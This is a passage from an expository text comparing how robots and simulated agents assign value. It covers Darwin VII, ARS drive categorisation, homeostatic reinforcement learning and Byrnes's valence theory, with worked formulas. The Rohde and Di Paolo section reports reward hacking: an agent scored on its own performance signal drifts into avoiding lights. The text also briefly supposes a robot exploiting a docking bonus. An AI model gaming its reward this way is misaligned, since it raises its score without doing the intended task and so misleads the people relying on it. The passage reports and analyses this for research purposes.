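The size of the difference is also hard to interpret. Both kinds of striped block tasted equally good, so if one pattern produced a larger difference than the other, the robot had probably seen it more often or more clearly. The size therefore depends on both how good a thing is and how well the robot has learned about it, which Albus kept apart by giving confidence its own variable. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* suggests thinking of value as the effort an agent is willing to spend to get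 a reward or avoid a punishment. Measuring that effort might separate the two. For example, an experimenter could put obstacles in front of two well-learned blocks and see which one the robot would work harder to reach.

### What the robots learned

Krichmar and Edelman trained seven versions of Darwin VII. All seven used the same body and overall anatomy, but each started with different random connections and had its own history of encounters. After ten presentations of good blocks and ten of bad ones, the group responded correctly more than 90% of the time. Untrained robots had picked up the two kinds equally often.

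These results support part of Edelman's theory. The designers did not have to know which of the 450,000 connections would end up representing stripes, and seven differently wired simulations all learned the task from the same value system. Krichmar reports that the devices developed similar responses, but that their connections changed in highly individual ways. However, the task was easy, with only two patterns to tell apart in one room, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would work in a home with many different objects and people.

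The robot could also revise what it had learned about the blocks, but not its rating of the tastes themselves. Edelman reports that when experimenters switched the tastes, the devices relearned the task. Relearning is probably easier when a pattern that used to taste good now tastes bad than the other way round. A robot that expects stripes to taste good picks up a striped block and finds out at once if the taste has changed. A robot that expects blobs to taste bad backs away, so it can discover that they now taste good only if it makes a mistake or something else brings a block into its gripper.

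An earlier robot in the series, Darwin V, provides better evidence that the value system matters. According to *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, the sight of an object gradually came to trigger Darwin V's value system even when the robot tasted nothing, which the paper calls acquired value. When the experimenters disabled acquired value, the value signal no longer shifted to cues that came before a taste, and the robot quickly lost its learned responses to bad objects. This is probably because a robot that avoids bad objects stops tasting them, so nothing reinforces the avoidance unless the sight of them can trigger the value system by itself.

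Darwin VII also had adjustable connections from sight and hearing to its value system, and Krichmar lists second-order conditioning among the behaviours studied. In second-order conditioning, an animal or robot learns that one cue predicts another cue, which predicts something good or bad. A tone might come to matter because it precedes the sight of stripes. More things can come to matter to the robot in this way, but each matters only because it predicts, directly or indirectly, a taste that the designers labelled good or bad.

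### An agent that evolved a performance signal

Rohde and Di Paolo wanted to know whether a signal that tracks how well an agent is doing can be separated from the way the agent behaves. They simulated a disc with two wheels and two light sensors, one pointing 60° to the left of straight ahead and the other 60° to the right. Each sensor covered 180° and registered only whether it detected light, not how far away the light was. Both sensors therefore detected a light within 30° of straight ahead, and neither detected one within 30° of straight behind.

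The experimenters evolved the agent's neural network. In each generation, they tested 30 networks on a series of lights in random places, kept the best third, and made mutated copies. Each network's score was roughly the product of two grades, one for how well the agent moved towards the lights and one for how well the output of an extra neuron tracked how close the agent was, so a network had to do both to score well. In the first experiments, the extra neuron had no influence on the wheels, so the agent could not use its output.

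Rohde and Di Paolo analysed one evolved network in detail because it was simple and used the most common strategy. It had no neurons between its sensors and its outputs, and hardly any memory. The table shows the agent's movement and the extra neuron's output in each situation.

| Sensors that detect light | Movement | Output | Usual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Slowly forward, turning slightly right | about 0 | Searching for the light |
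| Right only | A sharper turn to the right | about 0 | Searching for the light |
| Both | Almost straight, drifting right | about 0.5 | Approaching the light |
| Left only | A turn to the left | about 0.8 | Circling the light, or correcting course on the way |

By itself, the neuron rates light on the left as good, and light on the right, or no light, as bad. This rule makes no sense as a general measure of success at finding lights, yet the neuron's output closely followed the agent's real performance.

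It did so because of the way the agent moved. The agent turned right until its left sensor detected the light, drove towards it, and then circled it anticlockwise. On the way, it alternated between straight stretches, with an output of 0.5, and short left turns, with an output of 0.8. The straight stretches became shorter as the agent got closer, so the average output rose. If the agent spends 80% of its time going straight and 20% turning left, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. If it spends half its time on each, the average is 0.65. Once it is circling the light, the average is 0.8.

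An agent that found the light equally well but circled it clockwise would have the light on its right. The same neuron would output about 0 at the moment of success.

The output could be misleading even for the original agent. In one trial, the experimenters moved the light, which happened to end up on the agent's left. The output was high although the agent was still far away. Rohde and Di Paolo prefer to see this as "justified optimism", because the agent would soon reach the light. That is reasonable for this agent, whose movements do take it to a light on its left, but it means the output predicts success only while the agent keeps moving this way.

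### How light-seeking turned into light-avoidance

In Edelman's theory, value signals are supposed to change behaviour. Rohde and Di Paolo therefore tested what would happen if their signal directed learning. They froze the connections that produced the signal and let evolution change only the strengths of the three connections from the sensors to the motors. They also scored the agent on the signal alone, instead of on how well it approached the light.

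The agent got worse at finding lights almost at once, although its connections had changed very little. After 50 generations, it avoided them.

The signal rewarded an agent for having light on its left sensor and none on its right. The original agent scored about 0 while it searched and 0.5 on the straight stretches, so it averaged less than 0.8 over a trial. An agent that keeps the light on its left, at any distance, can score 0.8 nearly all the time. Once only the signal counted, there was no selection pressure to preserve the movements that brought the agent to the light. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

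Rohde and Di Paolo call this process semantic drift. The neuron still computed its output from the sensors in the same way, but a high output no longer meant that the agent was doing well at finding lights. It had meant this only when the agent moved in its original way, and learning changed how the agent moved.

A further experiment suggests that the problem was not unique to this agent. Rohde and Di Paolo noticed that agents evolved for both tasks were worse at finding lights than agents evolved for light-seeking alone, and suspected a trade-off between moving well and judging well. To test this, they took good light-seekers and evolved the performance signal in them, either keeping their movement fixed or letting it continue to evolve. They expected the agents whose movement could evolve to do better, because these could move in ways that made judging easier. But on average, the agents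 with fixed movement did better at both tasks. When movement kept evolving, good solutions were repeatedly lost. The signal was accurate only while behaviour stayed the same, which is a serious weakness in a signal meant to improve behaviour.

They also evolved networks in which the extra neuron could influence the rest. Most often, the neuron developed a connection to itself, which improved its estimates but not the agent's light-seeking. In some networks, though, light-seeking depended on the neuron. It was active roughly when the right sensor was not, and it slowed the right motor, which helped the agent turn left when the light moved out of the right sensor's range. The neuron was therefore part of the steering. Its activity also rose as the agent approached the light, so a researcher who recorded it might mistake it for the agent's value system, but its match with the agent's success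 may have been an accident.

### What so small an experiment can prove

Rohde and Di Paolo's single agent is enough to show that a signal can closely track an agent's success and still be a bad guide for learning. An engineer who finds a signal that closely tracks a working robot's success therefore can't assume that the robot will improve by maximising it.

The experiment proves less about value systems that designers build on purpose. Evolution had selected the signal for accuracy and had never tested it as a teacher, so its failure in that role isn't surprising. The "learning" was also a second round of evolution over generations of agents, not a change within one agent's lifetime. It adjusted only three connections in a task the agent could already do. Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge that a task requiring long-term adaptation would be an important next step.

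Darwin VII's taste sensor has an advantage over their signal because it measures a property of the block. The robot can't make a blobbed block conduct electricity by approaching it from another side, so a good taste means the same thing however the robot drives. Acquired value is less secure, because the sight of stripes is a useful signal only while striped blocks still taste good. But the robot will keep checking whether they do as long as it keeps picking them up.

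Rohde and Di Paolo grant that engineers can set up a robotics experiment rigidly enough to fix what a value signal means, and they don't dispute that living brains contain structures like the ones Edelman describes. They conclude that a value system can work only if it is fully separate from the behaviour it judges and has its meaning specified in advance. Darwin VII's taste sensor largely meets this condition. Their claim that semantic drift follows whenever a value system and behaviour influence each other goes further than their evidence, because they observed drift with only one kind of signal in one task.

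### Specific values, general values and the ghost in the machine

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska, whose criticism Rohde and Di Paolo take up, asks whether a value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine", a leftover inner judge that does the evaluating for the rest of the system. Edelman and his colleagues rejected the older kind of AI, in which a program prescribes in advance what to do in every situation. Rutkowska worries that they kept a small part of it, because someone still chooses the value system's sensors and criteria in advance. The value system fails if those sensors break, and it provides no guidance in situations that its designers did not foresee.

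The robot in the hallway could easily run into this problem. Suppose its designers copy Darwin VII but replace the taste sensor with a heat sensor in the gripper, so that the robot rates heat as bad. After gripping the kettle a few times, the robot will learn to avoid the sight of steam. It will learn nothing about the danger to a toddler, because the sensor can't detect a toddler's burn. This value system can't detect the combination that Pollock's agent had to store as an exception, however much experience the robot gets.

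The designers could try a broader value system, but that has a drawback too. The roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, whom Rohde and Di Paolo quote, argue that an autonomous agent needs some means of judging what is good for it. They also describe a trade-off in which a very specific value system allows little flexibility and a very general one doesn't restrict the agent's behaviour enough.

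Edelman and his colleague Olaf Sporns proposed a value system for reaching, which is at the specific end of the range. It becomes active when the hand gets close to its target, so it can teach an arm to reach, but it can't help decide what is worth reaching for. Curiosity is at the general end. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* describes a Sony AIBO robot dog with a built-in motivation to explore and learn new things. The dog learned to manipulate objects, starting with situations that were easy to learn from, moving on to harder ones, and avoiding those it could learn nothing from. Such curiosity would work in almost any room, but it might lead a household robot to push a kettle off the worktop while exploring.

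Defenders of built-in values reply that learning has to start from something. Krichmar and Röhrbein argue that an organism needs a value system to adapt its behaviour when something important happens. Without one, an agent would have no basis for learning from a burn while ignoring a change in the light. Pollock's agent also starts with built-in responses to bodily states, although he expects it to move far beyond them.

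Value systems can also be more flexible than Rutkowska's criticism suggests. The value system for reaching specifies the result but not the movements, so it could train a long arm or a short one. Sporns and Edelman allow for several interacting value systems, some more specific than others, which might reduce the trade-off. Acquired value also lets an agent respond to cues its designers never thought of, such as a particular tone before a particular block.

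Rohde and Di Paolo object that fixed values can work only in situations that resemble those of the past, and that they make new values impossible. Acquired value only partly answers this objection, because the agent learns new signs of good and bad but still judges by the old standard. Rutkowska describes the usual explanation of where that standard comes from as "buck passing to evolution", and the equivalent for a robot is to leave the standard to its designers.

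This objection is stronger against a theory of minds than against a household robot. A theory of human values has to explain how people came to care about things their ancestors didn't care about, whereas a household robot's owner may prefer that it can't change how it rates burns. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* still recommends that robots have a built-in assumption of what is good and bad for their own health and well-being. A robot that shares a kitchen with a toddler would need built-in signals for the toddler's well-being too, perhaps from a microphone that detects crying. Its designers would also have to decide which signal takes priority when they conflict, for instance when a kettle near the edge of the worktop is dangerous to the child but highly interesting to a curious robot.

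## Rating objects by the agent's own needs

Krichmar and Edelman wired Darwin VII to respond to some blocks as if they tasted good, but a good taste had no later benefit for the robot. Other designers give their agents drives, which are internal needs, such as hunger, that grow as a bodily variable moves away from its preferred level. These agents rate an object by what it would do for those needs, so they can rate the same bread highly before a meal and much lower after it.

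In *Integrated Drive Object Categorization in Cognitive Agents*, Schaat (2012) designed a system that rates objects by the agent's own needs. It is for the Artificial Recognition System (ARS), a Vienna University of Technology project that builds a simulated mind based on psychoanalytic theory. In a process Schaat calls "drive object categorization", the agent uses its memories of similar things to work out which needs an object could satisfy, and how well. This happens early in perception, when the agent doesn't need a label such as "apple".

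### What the agent remembers

Each drive in ARS has a source in the body, such as the stomach, and a strength between 0 and 1. Following Freud, ARS gives every source two drives, one libidinous and one aggressive. For the stomach, nourishment satisfies the libidinous drive and biting satisfies the aggressive one.

The agent's memory holds objects it has used before. Each memory lists the object's features and how far the object reduced each drive. In most of the simulations, a red round apple had reduced the nourishment drive by 0.7 and the biting drive by 0.8, while a red oval plum tomato had reduced them by 0.5 and 0.3. Schaat supplied these memories in advance because the ARS agent was meant to resemble a thirty-year-old and could not learn.

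The agent stores individual objects instead of one averaged "fruit", since an average loses information about which features occur together. It does not store where it used each object, so it rates a slice of bread the same in the kitchen as in the bathroom, and would still give Pollock's ice cream cone its full rating on the moon.

### From a red shape to a rating

When the agent sees something red and round, each of those features activates every remembered object that shares it. Each remembered object's similarity score is the total weight of the shared features divided by the highest total possible. If colour and shape count equally, the remembered apple scores 1 and the plum tomato, which shares only the colour, scores 0.5. The agent can ignore objects that no feature activates, so it doesn't have to search its whole memory.

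The agent's needs also activate memories. Each current drive searches for objects that satisfied it in the past, so a hungry agent expects food before it has recognised any. The formula for this expectation is:

expectation = sum, over the drives, of (strength of drive × past satisfaction × share covered) / sum of the drives' strengths.

The share of a drive that an object would cover is the object's past satisfaction of that drive divided by the drive's present strength, up to a maximum of 1. If an object once satisfied a drive by 0.6 and the drive now stands at 0.8, the object would cover 75% of it. If both stomach drives stand at 0.2, the apple would cover them completely, and its expectation score would be (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.75, compared with 0.4 for the tomato.

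The agent then takes a weighted average of the two scores. Similarity had a weight of 1 in the simulations. The weight of expectation grows with hunger. It starts at the strength of one drive, and each further drive adds its own strength times the remaining gap to 1, so two drives of 0.2 give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The apple's total is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.75) / 1.36 = 0.93, and the tomato's is 0.47.

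If the best match has exactly the features the agent sees and no other memory matches nearly as well, the agent uses that memory alone. Otherwise it averages the records of several of the best matches, giving more weight to those with higher totals. It uses more memories when it is less certain.

Each object therefore has a separate rating for each need. To decide which object to approach, the agent has to combine these ratings into one number, which Schaat calls the object's pleasure potential. He computes it with the same formula as expectation. Suppose an apple is rated 0.4 for nourishment and 0.7 for biting, and a tomato 0.5 and 0.3. When the nourishment drive is at 0.3 and the biting drive at 0.7, the apple's pleasure potential is 0.61 and the tomato's is 0.24. If the drives swap strengths, the apple's drops to 0.37 and the tomato's rises to 0.34.

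### Four sightings of a red fruit

Schaat tested the model on four sightings, with these results:

| What the agent sees | Drives (nourishment, biting) | Total for remembered apple | Total for remembered tomato | Resulting rating (nourishment, biting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apple that looks like no other memory | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| A plum tomato, when starving | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67, 0.58 |
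| An apple that looks just like a remembered round tomato | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| The same apple, when barely hungry | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60, 0.55 |

In the first case, appearance was enough to identify the apple. In the third, the apple and the round tomato matched equally well, so the agent chose the apple because apples had satisfied its hunger better. In the fourth, hunger was so weak that the gap between the two was only 0.03, below the required 0.1, so the agent averaged the two memories.

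The starving agent overrated a plum tomato in a test where Schaat gave it memories of an apple worth 0.9 for both drives and a plum tomato worth only 0.4 and 0.2. The tomato it saw matched its memory of a tomato exactly, but extreme hunger raised the apple's total above the tomato's. The agent averaged the two and rated the tomato at 0.67 and 0.58. Schaat accepts errors like this as part of modelling a human mind, and they occurred only when hunger was near its maximum and the apple was a nearly perfect food. Ambiguity is a more ordinary risk, since in the third case the agent would have decided on "apple" just as confidently if the fruit had been a round tomato.

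Schaat concludes that similarity is the more reliable criterion and that expectation matters only when an object's appearance is weak or ambiguous. The simulations support this, but their design made that result likely. The agent met only familiar objects with two features each, it could identify an object only through an exact match, and expectation could never have more weight than similarity. Four cases with hand-picked numbers also can't show how often hunger would help or mislead an agent in a more complex environment.

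The formula for pleasure potential has a flaw that the tests don't reveal. It divides by the total strength of the drives, so the overall level of hunger largely cancels out. An apple worth 0.7 to one drive and 0.8 to the other has a pleasure potential of 0.75 whether both drives stand at 0.05 or at 0.2. If both rise to 0.9, this falls to 0.63, because the apple no longer covers the whole need. The agent can use the number to choose between an apple and a tomato, but not to decide whether either is worth a walk across the room. The number also never drops below 0, so an object that would harm the agent scores the same as one that would have no effect on it.

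### Reward as a fall in drive

A model from neuroscience avoids both problems. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near their preferred levels, or set points. Drive is the distance of the body's present state from those set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces it:

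drive = (sum, over the needs, of |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after.

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises as a level moves away from its set point. If the agent has only one need, and n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the squared distance between the level and its set point. Suppose an agent's energy has a set point of 100 and a piece of bread adds 20.

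| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40² = 1600 | 20² = 400 | 1200 |
| 80 | 20² = 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 10² = 100 | 10² = 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 20² = 400 | −400 |

The bread is the same in every row. At an energy level of 90, eating it takes the agent from 10 below the set point to 10 above, which leaves the agent no better off. At 100, eating it does harm. Bread is good below 90 and bad above it, and nobody has to choose this zero point because the formula produces it.

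Other needs change the rating too. Suppose the agent at 60 is also thirsty, with its water level 40 below the set point. Its drive is then √(40⁴ + 40⁴) ≈ 2263 before the bread and √(20⁴ + 40⁴) ≈ 1649 after it, so the bread is worth only about 614. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one strong need reduced the appeal of things that served another, as hunger reduces the appeal of sex.

The same exponents make the agent cautious. At 60, a guaranteed piece of bread is worth 1200. An even chance of two pieces or none offers the same amount of bread on average, but its expected value is only 0.5 × 1600 + 0.5 × 0 = 800. Here the differences between ratings come from the shape of the drive function, whereas the designers of the hallway robot had to specify how much worse a fall was than a missed drawing.

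Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps itself as close to its set points as it can over time, provided it discounts both later rewards and later distances from those set points. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happens in between. A robot that ran its battery down from 90 to 5 and then charged it back to 90 would score the same as one that had stayed at 90. With discounting, the first robot scores lower, because its loss comes first and counts for more than the later gain.

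Such an agent can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated agents learned the same response because it kept them closer to the set point than doing nothing did.

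Learning from need raises the problem of dangerous mistakes again, since no animal can learn that a fatal temperature is bad by trying it. In a further simulation, an agent that knew nothing began 30 units from its set point and moved one unit up or down at a time. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units away. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each time the agent moves back through states it has already visited, it learns to avoid repeating its wrong steps. This protects an agent from slow dangers such as a draining battery, but it would be little use at the top of a staircase, where a single wrong step can be fatal.

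### Judging bread before digesting it

An animal has to judge how good a meal is before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell provide an estimate of this, which the brain uses to compute reward. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Schaat's store of remembered objects could provide a similar estimate from sight. Theories of homeostasis usually cover how good an outcome is but not how an agent recognises which objects would bring it about.

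An agent can wrongly estimate how well an object will meet its needs. Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek it because the taste leads them to expect energy. To model overeating, they add a fixed bonus for very tasty food. With a bonus of 500, the bread that scored −400 at the set point would score +100, and the agent would go on eating. Simulated agents with access to such food settled at an energy level above their set point. Similarly, if designers gave a household robot an extra reward for docking, it could start returning to its dock when it didn't need to.

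### A simulated agent with three needs

*Hedonic Value*, by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues, tested need-based reward in a simulated agent. "Hedonic value" is their term for the value an agent finds in an interaction, which depends on its internal state as well as on the object. The agent had three drives, hunger, fatigue and curiosity, which it could reduce by eating, resting in a shelter and interacting with an object, respectively. It wandered until it met something, chose a behaviour, and learned from the reward. It chose the behaviour it currently preferred 80% of the time and a random one otherwise.

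Cos and colleagues also based the reward on the fall in drive, but divided that fall by the distance that remained. With a single need, and leaving out a factor for how often the agent meets objects, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, and an equal fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1. The same meal therefore gives a larger reward to an agent that is nearly full. This is the reverse of Keramati and Gutkin's result and seems inconsistent with the opening of *Hedonic Value*, where the pleasure of eating fades as hunger does.

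When the agent has several needs, the formula still favours the more urgent ones. It counts only the part of a change that points straight towards the comfortable state, and that part is largest when the change reduces the largest drive. If hunger, fatigue and curiosity stand at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, reducing hunger by 0.1 scores about 0.052, while the same reduction in fatigue scores about 0.025.

The experiment ran the agent 20 times in each of three environments. In the ideal environment, every object allowed all three behaviours. In the abundant environment, the agent could interact with any object but could eat only the small ones and shelter only in the large ones. In the scarce environment, each object allowed only one behaviour, and the agent met an object about once every ten steps, compared with once every three or four in the abundant environment.

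| | Ideal | Abundant | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours needed to get from a deprived state to a comfortable one | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Choices that served the most urgent need | 72% | 65% | the agent mostly took whatever was on offer |

The random choices explain much of the shortfall from 100% in the first two environments. With the same learning system and reward formula, the agent in the scarce environment learned to use whatever the nearest object offered, which makes sense if the next chance to eat may be far away. On average, a behaviour achieved 88% of its full effect in the abundant environment and 54% in the scarce one, because more attempts failed there.

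Cos and colleagues never compared their agent with one given a fixed reward, so the experiment doesn't show that need-based reward works better. To argue that it does, they give the example of a glutton, who gets the same reward from every meal, keeps eating, and neglects his other needs. The argument is plausible, but a fixed-reward agent might have coped well enough in such simple worlds. Cos and colleagues also credit the agent's quick learning in the scarce environment to the factor for encounters, which makes rewards larger where objects are rare. That factor multiplies every reward in an environment by the same number, so it can affect how fast the agent learns but not which behaviour is best.

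### Whose needs they are

Enactivism, a school of thought about the mind that Di Paolo has helped to develop, makes the stronger claim that things are good or bad only for a system that has to maintain itself. A bacterium continually rebuilds its own body and would fall apart if it stopped. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps that process going, not because of its chemistry alone. On this view, value belongs to the relation between a fragile, self-maintaining system and its surroundings, so a module that computes a number doesn't create value.

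By this standard, none of the simulated agents has anything at stake. The ARS agent's hunger of 0.99 is just a variable with a high value. Cos and colleagues' agent stops working if its nutrition leaves the permitted range, but only because the programmers wrote a rule that stops it.

Putting the agent in a real body doesn't obviously help, because designers still choose its needs and set points. If the energy set point in the bread example were 70 instead of 100, bread would be worth 0 instead of 1200 to an agent whose energy is at 60. Designers can also invent needs that have nothing to do with survival. The agent's curiosity, for example, comes from a variable called restlessness, which can rise without limit and without stopping the agent from working. The objection is that such ratings still follow from the designers' choices, as Albus's weights did, though less directly.

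Defenders of need-based designs can reply that animals didn't choose their needs either. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents as quantities that evolution adjusts, and an animal's hunger is still its own even though it was inherited. They also point out that a set point doesn't have to be stored anywhere. A body's temperature or weight may settle where opposing processes balance, and the mathematics of drive describes that equally well. A robot's motors could likewise settle at a working temperature without an engineer specifying it.

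The reply is stronger for a physical robot than for a simulated one. An engineer can program a robot to rate a 5% charge as good, but its motors still won't run on an empty battery. The designers' choice can therefore be wrong for the robot, in a way that a choice of +2 for a drawing can't be. But an enactivist can answer that a robot with a flat battery only stops, and will work as before if someone charges it a month later, whereas an animal that has starved to death can't be revived. Present-day robots also don't rebuild their own parts as a bacterium does, so they have less to lose.

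Even if survival determines what is good for a robot, which is open to dispute, a household robot also has to keep a toddler safe from a hot kettle. The homeostatic formula can cover this because it works for any variable. Designers could add the distance between toddler and kettle, with a set point of two metres, and reward the robot for moving the kettle away. But the child's safety would not be the robot's own need in the enactive sense, since the robot would run just as well if the child were burned.

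## Ratings attached to learned concepts, on the model of the brain

A need-based agent can rate bread by its effect on the agent's energy, but a household robot also has to rate things that affect none of its bodily variables, such as a promise, a visitor or a scalded child. People rate such things through concepts they have learned. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, proposes a mechanism for this. Byrnes studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but his account is a hypothesis about the brain.

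On this account, one part of the brain produces a thought and another part gives it a valence, a single positive or negative number. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and if it contains a plan to move, the muscles will probably carry it out. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming in a good direction and tumbles into a random new one when the current one is bad.

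Ratings attach to thoughts, so one action can have several ratings. Byrnes gives the example of going to the gym, which appeals to someone when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution and repels them when they think of it as going to a loud, cold, smelly room. A robot built this way might rate "make tea for the visitor" as good and "carry boiling water past the toddler" as bad, even if both thoughts describe the same trip across the kitchen. Its behaviour would then depend on which thought came up first.

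Valence in this sense also differs from pleasure. Someone who is cold may be motivated by the thought of fetching a sweater from upstairs, even though they don't enjoy the walk.

### How "kettle" gets a positive rating

In *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes traces all valence back to innate drives, which are circuits that mark pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and probably hundreds of other things as good or bad. Most thoughts don't trigger a drive directly. Their valence comes from a critic, a learning system that estimates a thought's valence from past experience. If a thought does trigger a drive, the drive overrides the critic's estimate.

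Byrnes relates the critic's learning to a method from AI called temporal-difference learning, but leaves out the mathematics. In the standard version, each rating moves towards the reward received plus the rating of whatever comes next:

new rating = old rating + learning rate × (reward + discount × rating of what comes next − old rating).

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the same kind of signal that taught Darwin X to find its patch of reflective paper.

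Suppose a robot has a built-in drive that gives +8 when its owner smiles. In each trial, the robot sees the kettle, then has tea ready, then gets a smile. It updates its rating of "kettle" when the tea is ready, and its rating of "tea" when the owner smiles. Both ratings start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount is 0.9.

| Trial | New rating of "kettle" | New rating of "tea" |
|---|---|---|
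| 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (8 − 0) = 4 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 4 − 0) = 1.8 | 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6 |
| 3 | 1.8 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 6 − 1.8) = 3.6 | 6 + 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 7 |

The kettle gains nothing in the first trial, because "tea" is still worth 0 when the robot updates the kettle's rating. In later trials the kettle's rating rises because the tea has gained value from the smile. With more trials it would approach 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, although the kettle never produces a reward. A single accident could make the rating negative. If the robot grips the hot kettle and a damage sensor gives −20, the rating falls from 3.6 to 3.6 + 0.5 × (−20 − 3.6) = −8.2.

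Byrnes adds that the events can take place entirely in thought. If thinking of X often leads to thinking of Y, the rating of X moves towards that of Y. This would help with a problem in Pollock's design, where the agent might need to see a child burned before it learned the right exception. Suppose the robot already rates "scalded child" at −20 and its world model predicts that a toddler will grab the cord. Thinking of the kettle and then of the scald lowers the kettle's rating from 3.6 to 3.6 + 0.5 × (0.9 × (−20) − 3.6) = −7.2.

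Something still has to produce the −20 rating. Byrnes attributes such ratings in people to innate social drives such as compassion, and a robot's designers would have to build an equivalent. The method is also crude, because it rates the kettle as bad in general when only the combination of kettle and toddler deserves a bad rating.

The arrangement could also let a wrong bad rating persist, much as Darwin VII could go on avoiding blocks that had come to taste good. When no drive overrides the critic's guess, that guess becomes the valence the critic learns from, which Byrnes calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

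### Why goodness seems to sit in the object

People say "that's a bad idea" rather than "that idea produces a bad feeling in me". Byrnes thinks this reflects a kind of illusion. We know the world only through our thoughts, so a feeling that comes with every thought of a thing seems to be a property of the thing. He likes the moon and can't imagine it without an impression of coolness, so the coolness seems to belong to the moon itself. In fact, his brain has learned a rule that raises the valence of any thought that includes the moon.

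Albus's architecture builds this illusion into its data by storing a fear rating beside the weight in the kettle's frame. An engineer can use such a record safely as long as the system also records whose rating it is and when to recompute it.

### When a rating is a judgement

Byrnes thinks the valence of a thought is a real judgement in two cases. If the thought is a plan, such as "I'll move the kettle", a positive valence means the brain judges the plan worth carrying out. If the thought is of a possible future, such as a kettle safely at the back of the worktop, a positive valence means the brain judges that future worth bringing about. Both are snap judgements. Thinking longer can change them, but on Byrnes's account only by producing more thoughts, each with its own valence.

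Byrnes treats the valence of a concept as a learned rule of thumb that the more a plan or future involves the concept, the better (or worse) it probably is. Rating "religion" as good or bad doesn't judge a particular plan or future, and Byrnes points out that the concept covers both ancient Shinto rituals and a souvenir he bought at the Vatican. He also describes a friend who agrees with him on most questions of economic policy but dislikes "capitalism", while Byrnes likes it. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, which largely cancels out the difference.

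The rule of thumb misleads most when a concept is broad. A robot that rates "hot things" at −5 would avoid the kettle and the stove, but also the radiator and a sleeping cat. Byrnes recommends asking for specifics, such as which hot thing and what the plan is. He expects this habit to gradually weaken the ratings on broad concepts and strengthen those on specific features. He doesn't recommend dropping such ratings altogether, because a brain needs some way to assess new plans.

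Negative ratings cause another difficulty, because a brain that drops bad thoughts may drop the thought of a danger instead of planning to prevent it. Byrnes accepts that people often do this, for instance when they avoid thinking about how a plan they have hopes for might fail. They sometimes get around the problem by turning the danger into a goal, so that "the toddler might pull the cord" becomes "I want the cord out of reach". Some bad thoughts also persist, as in pain or anxious rumination, and Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, a mechanism separate from valence. A household robot would need a similar mechanism, or it could become less safe because it stops thinking about dangers.

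### Rating combinations of concepts

A thought usually contains several concepts, and Byrnes proposes that the critic's guess is roughly a weighted average of their valences. If "kettle" has a valence of +3.6 and "toddler" has +4, a thought that weights them equally gets +3.8. The average doesn't reflect the danger of the combination, and Albus's weighted sums have the same problem.

Byrnes discusses a similar objection, that the less people like an enemy, the more they like the thought of defeating it, even though that thought contains the disliked concept. In a passage he rewrote in June 2026, he replies that only the critic's guess is linear, and that an innate drive can override it. For thoughts about avoiding something bad, such as traffic, he suggests that people mostly picture the clear road. He admits that he hasn't worked out all the details. If he is right, the robot in the kettle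 example is safe only if one of its built-in drives reacts to the scald it imagines.

A designer could instead let the robot's predictions supply the missing concept. Imagine a network in which each concept is a node with a value. A situation activates some nodes directly and others by inference, and the rating is:

rating of situation = sum, over the nodes, of activity of the node × value of the node.

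If the robot sees the kettle and the toddler and infers a 40% chance of a scald, the rating is 1 × 3.6 + 1 × 4 + 0.4 × (−20) = −0.4. If the stair gate keeps the toddler out of the kitchen and the chance is 1%, the rating is +7.4. Unlike Pollock's agent, the robot doesn't need to store an exception for every dangerous combination, but it has to predict well.

Each node could also hold several values, such as usefulness and beauty. To merge them into one number, the designer would have to decide how much each matters.

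Such a network can spread ratings to things the robot has never used. A good experience with a kettle raises the rating of "kitchen appliance", which in turn raises the rating of "deep fryer". The network also counts some goods more than once. Suppose "making tea for a visitor" is rated +2, "hospitality" +3 and "kindness" +4. All three nodes are active when the robot makes the tea, so the act scores +9. There is a reason to add the ratings, since an act that is good at every level of generality may well be better than one that is good only in a narrow sense. But the total also depends on how finely the robot's concepts are divided. If the robot later learns a concept between "hospitality" and "kindness", such as "courtesy" at +3, the same act scores +12.

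### Reading values from a human's concepts

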